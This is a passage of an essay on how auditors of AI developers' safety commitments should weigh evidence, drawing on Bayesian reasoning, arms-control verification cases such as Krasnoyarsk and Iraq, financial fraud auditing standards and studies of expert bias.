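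If penalties don't deter violations, the auditor's prior probability of a violation shouldn't fall. An auditor who assumes that no company would break a commitment under his scrutiny will then dismiss flags that are probably correct. He should lower his prior only if he has evidence that the company's behaviour has improved, not just because his methods have.

Raising the fines would probably help, though theory gives some reason to doubt it. In standard inspection models, higher penalties lead the inspector to inspect less, and compliance depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties", but notes that offenders in laboratory experiments respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. The paradox should also be weaker in Illinois, where the law requires an annual audit regardless of the fine,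 although an auditor could still put less effort into each audit.

A more accurate system can also deter less. In a second example, O'Neill halves the rate of false signals but barely improves detection. The Observer then accuses more cautiously, and the probability of a violation rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both sides still prefer the new system because it spares them many false accusations. Companies may likewise welcome an audit that rarely accuses anyone wrongly, but their approval doesn't show that the audit deters breaches.

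O'Neill also assumes that his Observer can't commit in advance to accusing at a certain level of evidence, because a government can always change its mind. This may be too pessimistic for auditors, who could strengthen deterrence by publishing such a rule before the audit. But an auditor would then sometimes have to fail a company despite believing it had probably complied.

### How sure an auditor must be

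Whether a 27 per cent chance of breach is enough to fail a company depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of a breach after the auditor has weighed the evidence. If he passes the company, the expected cost is p times the cost of a wrong pass. If he fails it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong fail. Failing the company is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of a wrong fail ÷ (cost of a wrong fail + cost of a wrong pass)

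If a wrong pass does four times as much harm as a wrong fail, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. It is 50 per cent if both do equal harm, and 80 per cent if a wrong fail does four times as much harm as a wrong pass. The company with the 27 per cent flag would therefore fail at the first threshold and pass at the other two.

Many people will find the 20 per cent threshold unfair, since nearly three quarters of the companies failed on a flag that implies a 27 per cent chance of breach would have kept their commitment. The objection is reasonable, especially in Illinois, where breaking a framework is against the law. Anyone who gives it weight should count the injustice as part of the harm of a wrong fail, which raises the threshold. The auditor can also set different thresholds for different steps. Asking for more records does little harm to an innocent company, so a 20 per cent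 chance of breach is ample reason to do it, but a published verdict of breach should require a much higher chance.

The company should not decide how to weigh a wrong fail against a wrong pass, because a wrong fail mostly hurts the company, while a wrong pass may mainly harm strangers. The auditor also has his own interests, such as avoiding a lawsuit. A legislature or regulator is better placed to decide, and should do so before the audits begin, requiring less evidence to fail a company for a skipped pathogen test than for a late report. Illinois has not done this, since its law leaves "substantially complied" undefined. Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier AI audits have no generally accepted criteria, and propose an oversight body whose standards would need final government approval.

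Audits of online platforms in Europe show what can happen without such criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that EY, the accounting firm auditing Facebook, agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, that Meta was responsible for interpreting the law and defining its ambiguous terms. Facebook was then free to define "timely" as 72 hours. Holznagel found no case where EY told Meta that its interpretation was insufficient. These audits concern content moderation and similar duties, not AI safety, but an auditor of an AI developer could sign the same kind of contract.

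### When missing records count against the company

Missing records are evidence of a breach only if records are more likely to be missing when a breach has occurred. In the pathogen case, the company deletes its logs on a schedule. If it adopted the schedule long ago and applies it to every log, the entries from before the release would be gone whether or not anyone ran the test. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the missing entries are not evidence for or against a breach.

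A missing log would be stronger evidence of a breach if the company normally kept its logs for a year and only this one was missing. Suppose such a gap occurs in 30 per cent of cases with a breach and 3 per cent of cases without one. The likelihood ratio would be 10, which would raise a prior probability of 10 per cent to 53 per cent. The auditor should therefore find out what the company usually keeps before deciding what a gap means. He could also agree with the company on a list of records it will keep for the next audit, so that any later gap would be stronger evidence.

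The surviving records can be more informative than the missing ones. The company ran a third of the pathogen questions after the release. Suppose a company that had missed the deadline would show this pattern 90 per cent of the time, and a company that had tested properly and was only repeating some questions would show it 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which raises the probability that the company missed the deadline from a prior of 10 per cent to 33 per cent. The letter from the head of the safety team barely changes this estimate, because she would probably have written it in either case.

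A company's refusal to hand over existing records is usually stronger evidence of a violation than a gap in the records, since a company that complied would often benefit from showing them. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, citing existing standards for financial audits, and add that companies should have access to fair arbitration. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. They also suggest making the refusal itself a breach of procedure. Treating it this way is safer when a company may have a legitimate reason to refuse, such as legal privilege, because the auditor can report the refusal without guessing what the records contain.

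The Digital Services Act requires platforms to preserve the documents behind their risk assessments. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the consulting firm FTI, auditing X, could not verify that X had kept these documents or even created them, and gave "no conclusion". This seems generous, because a company that has kept its documents can normally produce them. When a commitment is to keep records, an auditor should treat an unexplained failure to produce them as strong evidence of a breach.

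An auditor also should not replace a missing file in his sample with another one, because a company could then remove a breach from the sample by losing the file. If he draws 15 decisions and finds that 12 were compliant and three have no records, he should report both numbers.

### "Cannot be determined"

The 20 per cent threshold applies only if the auditor must choose between pass and fail. A third verdict, "cannot be determined", changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong fail carries a loss of 1, a wrong pass a loss of 4, and an undetermined verdict a loss of 0.4, because it leaves the public without an answer and somebody has to investigate further. If p is the probability that the company broke its commitment, the expected loss is 4p for a pass and 1 − p for a fail. The undetermined verdict therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 10 and 60 per cent, which includes the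 pathogen case at 33 per cent.

Without the option of an undetermined verdict, the auditor would have to present a guess as a conclusion. But the calculation also shows how he could abuse this option. If it has no downside for him, he will prefer it whenever he has any doubt, because it protects him from lawsuits, spares him work and doesn't offend the client.

The first audits under the Digital Services Act suggest that this danger is real. The law provides for three opinions ("positive", "positive with comments" and "negative") and requires auditors who could not give one to explain why (reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion about Facebook. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating the company and might have contrary evidence, although it also reported that Facebook had "cooperated fully". For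 similar reasons, auditors gave four platforms no opinion on some of the law's central duties. Albert suspects that the auditors were worried about liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

EY's reasoning is weak because somebody else might always have evidence that the auditor lacks. Auditors should judge the evidence they can obtain and state its limits. FTI did this in its audit of X, which the Commission was also investigating, and found breaches. If auditors of AI developers followed EY's example, they could withhold a verdict on any commitment once a state attorney general began to investigate it, even though the public most needs verdicts on those commitments.

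Undetermined verdicts can also disappear from later accounts. Meta (2024) announced that over 90 per cent of the conclusions in its audit showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". Both statements can be true even though the audit reached no conclusion on 14 provisions. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, compared the platform audits and reported that positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent in the second year and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. These shares and the share of "positive with comments" opinions add up to 100 per cent in both years, so the percentages exclude provisions without an opinion. A summary of an AI audit should give the number of undetermined commitments beside the numbers kept and broken.

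A company can exploit a verdict of "cannot be determined" by keeping poor records, if it expects that verdict to do it less harm than "broken". Critics of the company can also exploit the verdict by treating every open question as proof of guilt. When the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms treaties in 1987, a pro-arms-control group disputed most of them. O'Neill found that six of the disagreements were purely about uncertain facts. He argues that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations in the hope of weakening the treaties, and that they created doubt because people misunderstood what uncertainty means.

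Both abuses are harder if an undetermined verdict leads to further work. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, a focused investigation of the doubtful area, more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, a pause in the activity. A focused investigation may settle the question, and its cost gives the company a reason to keep better records.

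Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from committing one serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. Penalizing a company this way would be hard to justify after a single undetermined verdict, which may result from an honest accident. A partial penalty becomes more reasonable if the same commitment is undetermined three years in a row because the company still has not kept the records it agreed to keep.

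## Judging intent: mistake, negligence or deception

Suppose the auditor of the pathogen test finds a surviving record proving that the questions run on the Friday after release had never been run before. The company missed its deadline, so the verdict on that commitment is "broken". The auditor may still want to know why, but there is usually less evidence about that. An engineer may have misread a progress bar and believed the test had finished, or it may have been nobody's job to check. The head of the safety team may also have known that a third of the test was missing when she approved the release.

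The misread progress bar is an *error*, provided the engineer took reasonable care. If nobody was assigned to check, the company was *negligent*, meaning that it didn't intend the breach but took less care than a competent company would. In the last case the breach was deliberate. *Deception* is a separate matter, because it concerns what the company told other people, and it can follow any kind of breach. For example, the company may have lied in its letter about the engineer's mistake, even if the mistake itself was innocent.

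An auditor should ask separately whether the company broke the commitment, whether it meant to, and whether it will do so again. These questions need different evidence, and many verdicts don't depend on intent. Auditors may still be tempted to answer all three from a general impression of the company.

| What the auditor has to decide | Does it depend on intent? |
|---|---|
| Whether a test met its deadline | No. The dates settle it. |
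| Whether the company published what it promised | No. |
| Whether the company kept a promise that depends on its own beliefs, such as Anthropic's promise to delay development while it believes it is in the lead | In part. The auditor has to find out what managers really believed. |
| Whether the company deceived the auditor or the public | Yes. A false statement may be an honest mistake. |
| How severe a sanction the breach deserves | Usually. Most people would punish a lie more heavily than a slip. |
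| How far to trust the company's other representations | Yes. A lie casts doubt on the speaker's honesty, a slip only on his care. |
| Whether the company will do it again | In part. The cause of the breach, and whether anyone has removed it, matter at least as much. |

How much a company is to blame for a breach is a poor predictor of whether it will commit another. A well-meaning company may miss every deadline because nobody checks the tests, while a company that knowingly released one model too early may have since given someone outside the product team the power to stop a release. In Illinois, the auditor must report the reasons for any material deviation, but can often establish a reason such as "nobody was assigned to check" without knowing what anyone intended.

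### Kinds of breach, and whose intent counts

Arms control has a longer record of such disputes. Allan Krass classified them in 1985 in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a book on checking treaty compliance from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. His categories range from deliberate violation to no violation at all. In the right-hand column, only the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is real.

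| Kind of case | Krass's example | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate breach for advantage | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | Managers skip a test to release sooner, and hide it |
| Within the letter of the agreement but against its spirit | American work on missile defence, according to the Soviet Union | A company calls a release a "preview" because its framework covers only full releases |
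| Unintended breach through negligence at the top | CIA researchers hid toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed | A team uses an old checklist that omits a new test |
| Permitted, but makes checking harder | Soviet encryption of data from missile tests, on one reading of the American charges | A company keeps its logs for a shorter time |
| Disputed interpretation | A Soviet missile that only the United States counted as a prohibited "heavy" one | Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards |
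| No breach, but misread evidence | Probably, each side's charges about the other's nuclear tests | A clock set to the wrong time zone makes a punctual test look late |

Asking whether a company meant to break a commitment can be misleading, because some of its people may have known about the breach while others did not. The CIA researchers who kept toxins knew they were disobeying an order to destroy them, while the government that gave the order was at worst careless. Likewise, an engineer might hide a missed test from his own managers. An auditor should report who knew what and when, and in particular whether anyone with authority over a model's release knew.

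### Counting suspicion twice

Suppose two auditors examine the same late timestamps and agree that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8. The first auditor thought beforehand that there was a 5 per cent chance of a breach, while the second, who knows of earlier trouble at the company, put it at 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, he should now believe there is a 30 per cent chance of a breach and she should believe there is an 84 per cent chance:

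First auditor: 1 to 19, multiplied by 8, is 8 to 19, or 30%

Second auditor: 2 to 3, multiplied by 8, is 16 to 3, or 84%

Neither has made a mistake. They disagree because they started with different priors, and they could discuss whether the earlier trouble justifies starting at 40 per cent.

But suppose the second auditor's distrust of the company also leads her to raise the timestamps' likelihood ratio to 16. She then reaches 91 per cent. Her distrust was already in her prior, so she has counted it twice. She would have reached the same result by reading the evidence correctly and starting from 57 per cent, a figure she never defended and may not know she used. Trust can be counted twice as well. If the first auditor halves the ratio to 4 because he thinks the company is honest, he ends at 17 per cent instead of 30.

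Distrust is a legitimate reason to reassess some kinds of evidence. Suppose that a company with a reliable archive can show a test report dated on time in 95 per cent of the cases where it tested on time and 5 per cent of the cases where it tested late. Such a report should reduce the second auditor's estimate that the company tested late from 40 per cent to about 3. If she has proof that this company backdates reports, she might expect to see such a report in 60 per cent of the cases where it tested late. The same report then reduces her estimate only to 30 per cent. She can take the backdating into account here without double counting, because it affects how easily the company could have produced the report after a breach. It gives her no reason to find a late timestamp more damning, since a company that forges its records would be the least likely to leave one.

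In SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, another chapter of the same book, Krass describes a statistical model in which observers can confirm opposite beliefs from the same data. A country moves a permitted number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters, and opens some shelters at random for the other side to inspect by satellite. Suppose the treaty allows 100 launchers in 1,000 shelters and the country opens 50 of the shelters. The observers should expect to see about five launchers if the country complies, and seven or eight if it has secretly built 50 more. Six launchers would be roughly consistent with either, so a trusting observer can take that count as confirming compliance and a suspicious one as confirming cheating, even though it hardly favours either view.

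Krass also recounts an experiment in which inspection itself produced distrust. Each student supervised two workers and could watch one closely but not the other. The experimenters made both workers appear to produce the same amount. When the students later had to choose which worker needed closer watching, almost all of them chose the one they had already been watching, since they had reason to suspect that he worked only because he was watched. An auditor who spends months inside one developer and a week inside another could come to distrust the first for equally poor reasons.

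Double counting is harder to notice when it is spread across several documents. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) describes an example from American intelligence reports. The agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate the Soviet Union's future military strength, then used those estimates to infer its intentions. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by assuming that a company cuts corners, concluding that its missing logs would probably have shown late tests, and citing those late tests as proof that it cuts corners.

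### Krasnoyarsk: a breach that was real and a purpose that was not

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory and facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads, so the treaty strictly limited radars there. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files, it stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast, across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration considered it "almost certainly" a violation.

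The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed turning it into an international space centre. But in October 1989 he told the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty and that the leadership had known this for some time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union began dismantling it the following spring.

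The Americans who suspected a breach and a false explanation were right, but many of them also thought they knew what the radar was for. According to the press report, they believed it was part of a nationwide missile defence, and hardliners saw it as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon draws on a book by two Soviet experts who had worked on arms control to explain that the radar was for early warning. A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in harsh weather without infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland, where they could use the "not entirely false" cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

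On this account, the Soviet Union knowingly broke the treaty, but to save money and effort rather than to build a forbidden defence. An observer who took the lie as evidence that it was building one would have badly misjudged what the Soviet Union was likely to do next. Similarly, a company may skip a test to save a week and then lie about it. The lie is serious, but it isn't evidence that the company wanted to hide a dangerous result.

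An internal Soviet memo from 1987 supports this distinction. In *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, cited American radars in Greenland and Britain and suggested that both sides drop their complaints. They did not defend the radar's location, but they dismissed the claim that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a nationwide missile defence as biased and untrue. A memo written to prepare for a summit isn't proof, but the later accounts also support this denial. The government had given a false explanation of the radar, yet its denial of the larger charge was probably true. An auditor who catches a company in one lie should recheck its other statements without assuming that they are all false.

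People with very different opinions of the Soviet Union agreed about the breach. Krepon lists prominent supporters of arms control, including Paul Warnke, George Kennan and Robert McNamara, who publicly called the radar a violation or rejected the Soviet explanation. They didn't have to settle what the radar was for, because the treaty specified where such radars could stand. When Moscow offered to remove the radar's electronics, the Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* likewise argued that its location was a violation with or without them. When evidence is this strong, the prior hardly matters. With a likelihood ratio of 200, an auditor who starts with a 5 per cent probability of a breach ends at 91 per cent, and one who starts at 40 per cent ends at 99.

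Krass himself shows the danger of being too generous. In 1985 he cited a large Soviet radar, probably this one, as a case where activity that looks prohibited may have an innocent explanation, such as space tracking. But he was considering the radar's function, and its location was enough to establish the breach.

### Iraq: when finding nothing looked like concealment

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments maintained that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. They had good reasons to be suspicious, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to United Nations inspectors in the 1990s. But neither the inspectors who returned in late 2002 nor the teams that searched the country after the invasion found stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its stocks in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not prove that they were gone.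 A commission appointed by President George W. Bush concluded in 2005 that American analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have such weapons. They had also tended to explain the lack of evidence for the weapons as Iraqi deception.

This reasoning is wrong because, if finding weapons would raise the probability that they exist, a search that finds nothing must lower it. Skilful concealment makes the reduction smaller, but can't eliminate or reverse it. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that there are hidden weapons, but expects any search to miss them 70 per cent of the time because the other side is so good at hiding them. One fruitless search should reduce his confidence to 86 per cent, and five independent ones to about 60 per cent.

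American politicians had made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when Democrats accused President Eisenhower, without hard evidence, of letting the Soviet Union take an enormous lead in long-range missiles. Krass cites a historical account in which John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor treated the lack of evidence of a large-scale Soviet missile deployment as a sign that one was about to happen.

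An auditor of an AI developer can fall into the same trap if he looks for signs that staff ran tests late, finds none, and decides the company must be good at hiding them. Before he searches, he should write down what he would expect to find at a company that had complied. If every possible result would confirm his suspicion, the search is pointless. He should be equally careful when he trusts the company. Krass's examples of complacency include Stalin, who was so sure Hitler would keep their non-aggression pact that he ignored obvious German preparations to invade.

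Krasnoyarsk and Iraq can't show how often suspicion is justified, because both are famous for how they ended. But the evidence was very different. At Krasnoyarsk, observers had a clear rule and a building in the wrong place, whereas in Iraq they had missing records, which they interpreted based on the country's bad reputation.

### Which signs of intent people notice

One theory holds that observers should judge intentions by actions that would put someone with other intentions at a disadvantage. A country can promise peace whether it wants peace or is planning a war, so the promise is almost worthless as evidence. Withdrawing an army is more informative, because it would make a planned attack harder.

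Yarhi-Milo tested how far leaders and intelligence agencies follow this advice by studying British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The theory explained some changes of mind, such as the British reaction to Germany's takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1939. But leaders often disagreed about what an action meant, even when it was very costly. Carter changed his view of the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought it merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, didn't change his mind despite a series of costly concessions by Mikhail Gorbachev.

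Leaders also relied heavily on personal impressions. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain and several colleagues judged Hitler's intentions from private meetings with him and from his spoken assurances. They paid attention to tone, mannerisms and mood, which are easy to fake. Meetings with Gorbachev likewise did much to change Reagan's opinion. Intelligence agencies were experts at counting weapons, so they inferred intentions largely from the counts instead.

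Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether the observers were right, so her study doesn't show that impressions mislead more often than weapon counts do. It also covered only officials in Western democracies judging dictatorships. Still, both habits are easy to imagine in an audit. An audit partner who has had dinner with the head of safety may rely on the impression she made. A junior auditor who has spent a month with the records may treat untidy files as proof of bad faith.

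Actions that go against a company's immediate interests are better evidence of its intent than its statements are. A developer determined to hide breaches would be unlikely to delay a profitable release to finish a test, or to report a breach that the auditor would probably have missed. It would be about as likely as an honest developer to say that safety is its highest priority, so that statement is little evidence either way.

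### How financial auditors separate fraud from error

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes rules for auditors in many countries, covers this problem for financial audits in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). The revised standard applies to financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. It distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind a misstatement was intentional. Fraud must also involve deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. The auditor may identify or suspect fraud, but does not decide whether it has occurred in the legal sense.

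The standard says that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often alter records or override controls. It also says that procedures that detect errors well may not detect fraud. For instance, an auditor who checks an AI developer's logs for gaps will find careless record-keeping but not a competent forgery. Auditors working below the highest assurance level of Brundage and colleagues should therefore claim at most that they found no sign of deception.

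Before the detailed work begins, the audit team must discuss the company's culture, any past fraud and three kinds of *fraud risk factor*: an incentive or pressure to commit fraud, an opportunity, and an attitude that would justify it. Even without warning signs, the team presumes a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue, and it always treats the possibility that managers will override controls as a risk. The auditor designs tests for these and any other risks he has identified, and makes some of the tests unpredictable. He must not bias them towards evidence that supports the managers or away from evidence that contradicts them. He still needs evidence about a particular figure to conclude that it is wrong.

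If the auditor suspects fraud, he must question managers at an appropriate level and assess anything the company has done to investigate or fix the problem. If he finds a misstatement due to fraud, he must also reconsider how reliable the managers' representations and his earlier evidence were. In the pathogen case, proof that the head of the safety team had knowingly written a false letter would require him to recheck every verdict that relied on her word. If she had made an honest mistake in the letter, he would need to check only the statements she had based on the same faulty source.

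AI auditors could adopt most of this standard, with two changes. First, they would need a separate category for negligence. The standard treats a careful accountant's slip and a careless accountant's slip as errors, which makes sense when the main question is whether the accounts are right, but a safety auditor also needs to know whether the company's precautions will work next time. Second, financial auditors can measure a misstatement against accounting rules, whereas people may dispute whether an AI developer broke its commitment at all. In that case, the auditor should settle what the commitment required before asking whether anyone meant to break it.

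### The case for using reputation and motive

A company's past record gives an auditor useful information. If a developer ran tests late in each of the past two years and has changed nothing since, it is more likely to test late again than a company that has always tested on time. Motive can be informative too. A team that would have lost a large contract by waiting had a stronger reason to skip a test than a team with no deadline. Financial auditors must consider both record and motive, and it would be odd for auditors of potentially dangerous technology to be less suspicious.

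Critics can reply that every AI developer has a motive to release early, so the motive can't distinguish those that broke a promise from those that kept it. A developer's reputation may rest on rumours, or on earlier verdicts that the reputation itself influenced. Krass points out that when people already presume guilt, even a disproved accusation leaves a taint. A reputation can also become impossible to improve. Krass cites a study of John Foster Dulles, secretary of state under President Eisenhower, which found no correlation between what the Soviet Union did and what Dulles thought of it. Soviet officials who wanted better relations could have done nothing to convince him, and a company in the same position would have little reason to reform.

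Another objection to judging intent by reputation is that it is unfair, because a company can't rebut a claim about its character as easily as a claim about a specific act, such as running a test on Friday. The same objection applies when the reputation is good, since auditors can treat an admired developer more leniently than a less admired rival on identical evidence.

The case for using reputation and motive is strongest when the auditor is deciding where to look and how much corroboration to demand. The critics are right that the finding itself should rest on evidence that an auditor with no opinion of the company could check. Specific facts also deserve more weight than general character. A record showing that the same team backdated a report last year is direct evidence about whether this year's report is genuine, while a belief that the chief executive is untrustworthy is very weak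 evidence. If the auditor's prior opinion of the company affected the verdict, the auditor should state that opinion and the reasons for it, so that readers can see what the verdict would be without it.

### Where companies differ from states

Arms control offers useful warnings about judging intent, but states, unlike companies, are equals that no authority can compel to accept an inspection. Krass feared that intrusive inspections between hostile states would deepen their distrust. He contrasted such inspections with tax audits and airport searches, which citizens tolerate because they accept the authority behind them or have no choice. An audit required by Illinois resembles a tax audit, while the voluntary assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to a treaty, since the companies can decline to renew them if they feel insulted.

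AI auditors also have different interests from the governments that judged Soviet compliance. Those governments were the Soviet Union's military rivals, and some officials wanted the treaties to fail. An auditor isn't the company's rival, and if the company pays him, he has a reason to think well of it. Lessons about excessive suspicion may therefore be less relevant to AI audits than lessons about complacency.

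Companies are in some ways easier to investigate than rival states. Intelligence agencies had to infer Soviet motives from satellite pictures and speeches, and the reasons for the Krasnoyarsk site became clear only when insiders explained them. An auditor with enough access can read the messages staff exchanged on the day of the release and interview the people who wrote them. The auditor's question is also narrower. The leaders Yarhi-Milo studied were trying to judge a rival's long-term political plans, whereas an auditor may only need to know whether two managers had seen the unfinished test by Monday morning.

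On the other hand, a company can hide a breach more easily than a superpower could. Krass argued that a violation large enough to change the military balance would take years and involve so many people that it could hardly stay secret. But a few people at an AI developer can skip a safety test in an afternoon, even if the consequences are grave. The absence of leaks is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance there than it was in the superpowers' arms race.

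## How auditors' own judgement goes wrong

An auditor with no opinion of a company can still be biased towards it because it is a client. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer and decided whether the company's proposed accounts complied. Half read that the company had hired them as its outside auditor, and half that they were working for a potential investor in the company. The auditors working for the company approved 29 per cent of the accounts, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

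Approval rates were low because the researchers had chosen accounts at the edge of what the rules allow. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. If an imaginary client could sway them under these conditions, a real one might have more influence. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it doesn't show whether working for the company made auditors lenient or working for the investor made them strict.

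### Bias that auditors don't notice

The auditors may have known that they were being generous. To test whether such judgements are sincere, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with 112 people recruited mostly around two universities. In each group of four, one person tried to sell a fictional company, another tried to buy it, and each had an agent who advised on its value. The agents then gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

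In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups would have earned more by being impartial, so they probably believed their own figures. They also underestimated their bias. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the other experiment, 57 per cent of the agents bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25 per cent had.

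One explanation is that people who have argued for one side remember its arguments more easily afterwards. This could affect an AI auditor who helped a company write its controls and then had to decide whether a late test was a "material" deviation. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

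Agents on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than agents whose pay depended on the sale price. A few minutes getting to know the client made no significant difference either. But each combination of role and condition had only about nine agents, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Loyalty to whoever did the hiring

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists have a professional duty to be impartial whichever side hires them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues deceived 108 of these experts to test whether they were impartial. The researchers offered free training in two tests used to assess sex offenders, in return for paid work scoring case files. When the experts came back to do the work, a lawyer told half that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented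 the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, he briefed them for 15 minutes, and only four of the 108 guessed that the job was an experiment.

All the experts scored the same offenders. One of the tests was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits on which a score of 30 or more usually counts as a warning. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. Experience made no difference, but not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased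 By the Side That Retains Them*.

The largest effect size (*d*) was 0.85, meaning the two sides' average scores differed by 0.85 of the typical spread of scores within a side. The gap between the two groups of accounting auditors comes to about 0.4 on the same measure.

The bias was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which is more standardized. If audits work the same way, grading the maturity of a whole process from one to five leaves more room for bias than checking whether meeting minutes exist.

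Bias can also affect how an expert reports an undisputed result. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a survey of 109 experts who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting scores in ways that made the risk look as low as possible. An AI auditor who found three breaches in 30 releases could similarly report either that the company was 90 per cent compliant or that one release in ten broke the rule.

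A survey can't show that the work caused the preference. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that most of the evidence on expert bias comes from actual cases and cannot explain its cause. Defence lawyers may hire experts who were already lenient. A developer that can choose its auditor could also choose a lenient one, and would then have no need to influence the auditor's judgement.

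A recent German experiment found much weaker signs of loyalty. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant read that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Those working for the defence found the allegation less credible than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, but the differences among the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Who hired them had a small but statistically significant effect on which evidence participants considered most important. Those working for the defence also found the case easier than those working for the court did, perhaps because they had heard only one side of it.

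This result does not prove that the bias is absent. The researchers had planned for 206 participants, and credibility ratings were low in every group, which left little room for differences. But Otzipka and Volbert report that two earlier teams had used the same hiring letters, and only one of them produced the bias. The bias seems real but inconsistent, at least when a letter is the expert's only tie to a client.

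### What the auditor expects to find

Expectations can mislead experts even when they have no client to please. The neuroscientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues gave experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had declared a match in real cases years earlier. The examiners didn't realize they had seen the prints before, and they were told a story implying that the prints came from different people. Most of them no longer called the prints a match. Only a handful of examiners took part, so the experiment shows that irrelevant context can change an expert's judgement, but not how often it does.

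*Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* defines *confirmation bias* as the tendency to look for, accept or interpret information in a way that confirms what one already presumes. In the pathogen case, an auditor who reads the letter from the head of the safety team before he opens the log may see the late runs as repeats. If a colleague has just told him that the company rushes its releases, he may see the same entries as first runs. (Auditors can limit this by controlling what they learn and when.)

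Expectations could distort model testing more, because evaluators create much of the evidence themselves. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn that when evaluators can test a model only through its inputs and outputs, the results depend on how they design the inputs. Their concern is the lack of access, but evaluators' expectations could also affect which inputs they choose.

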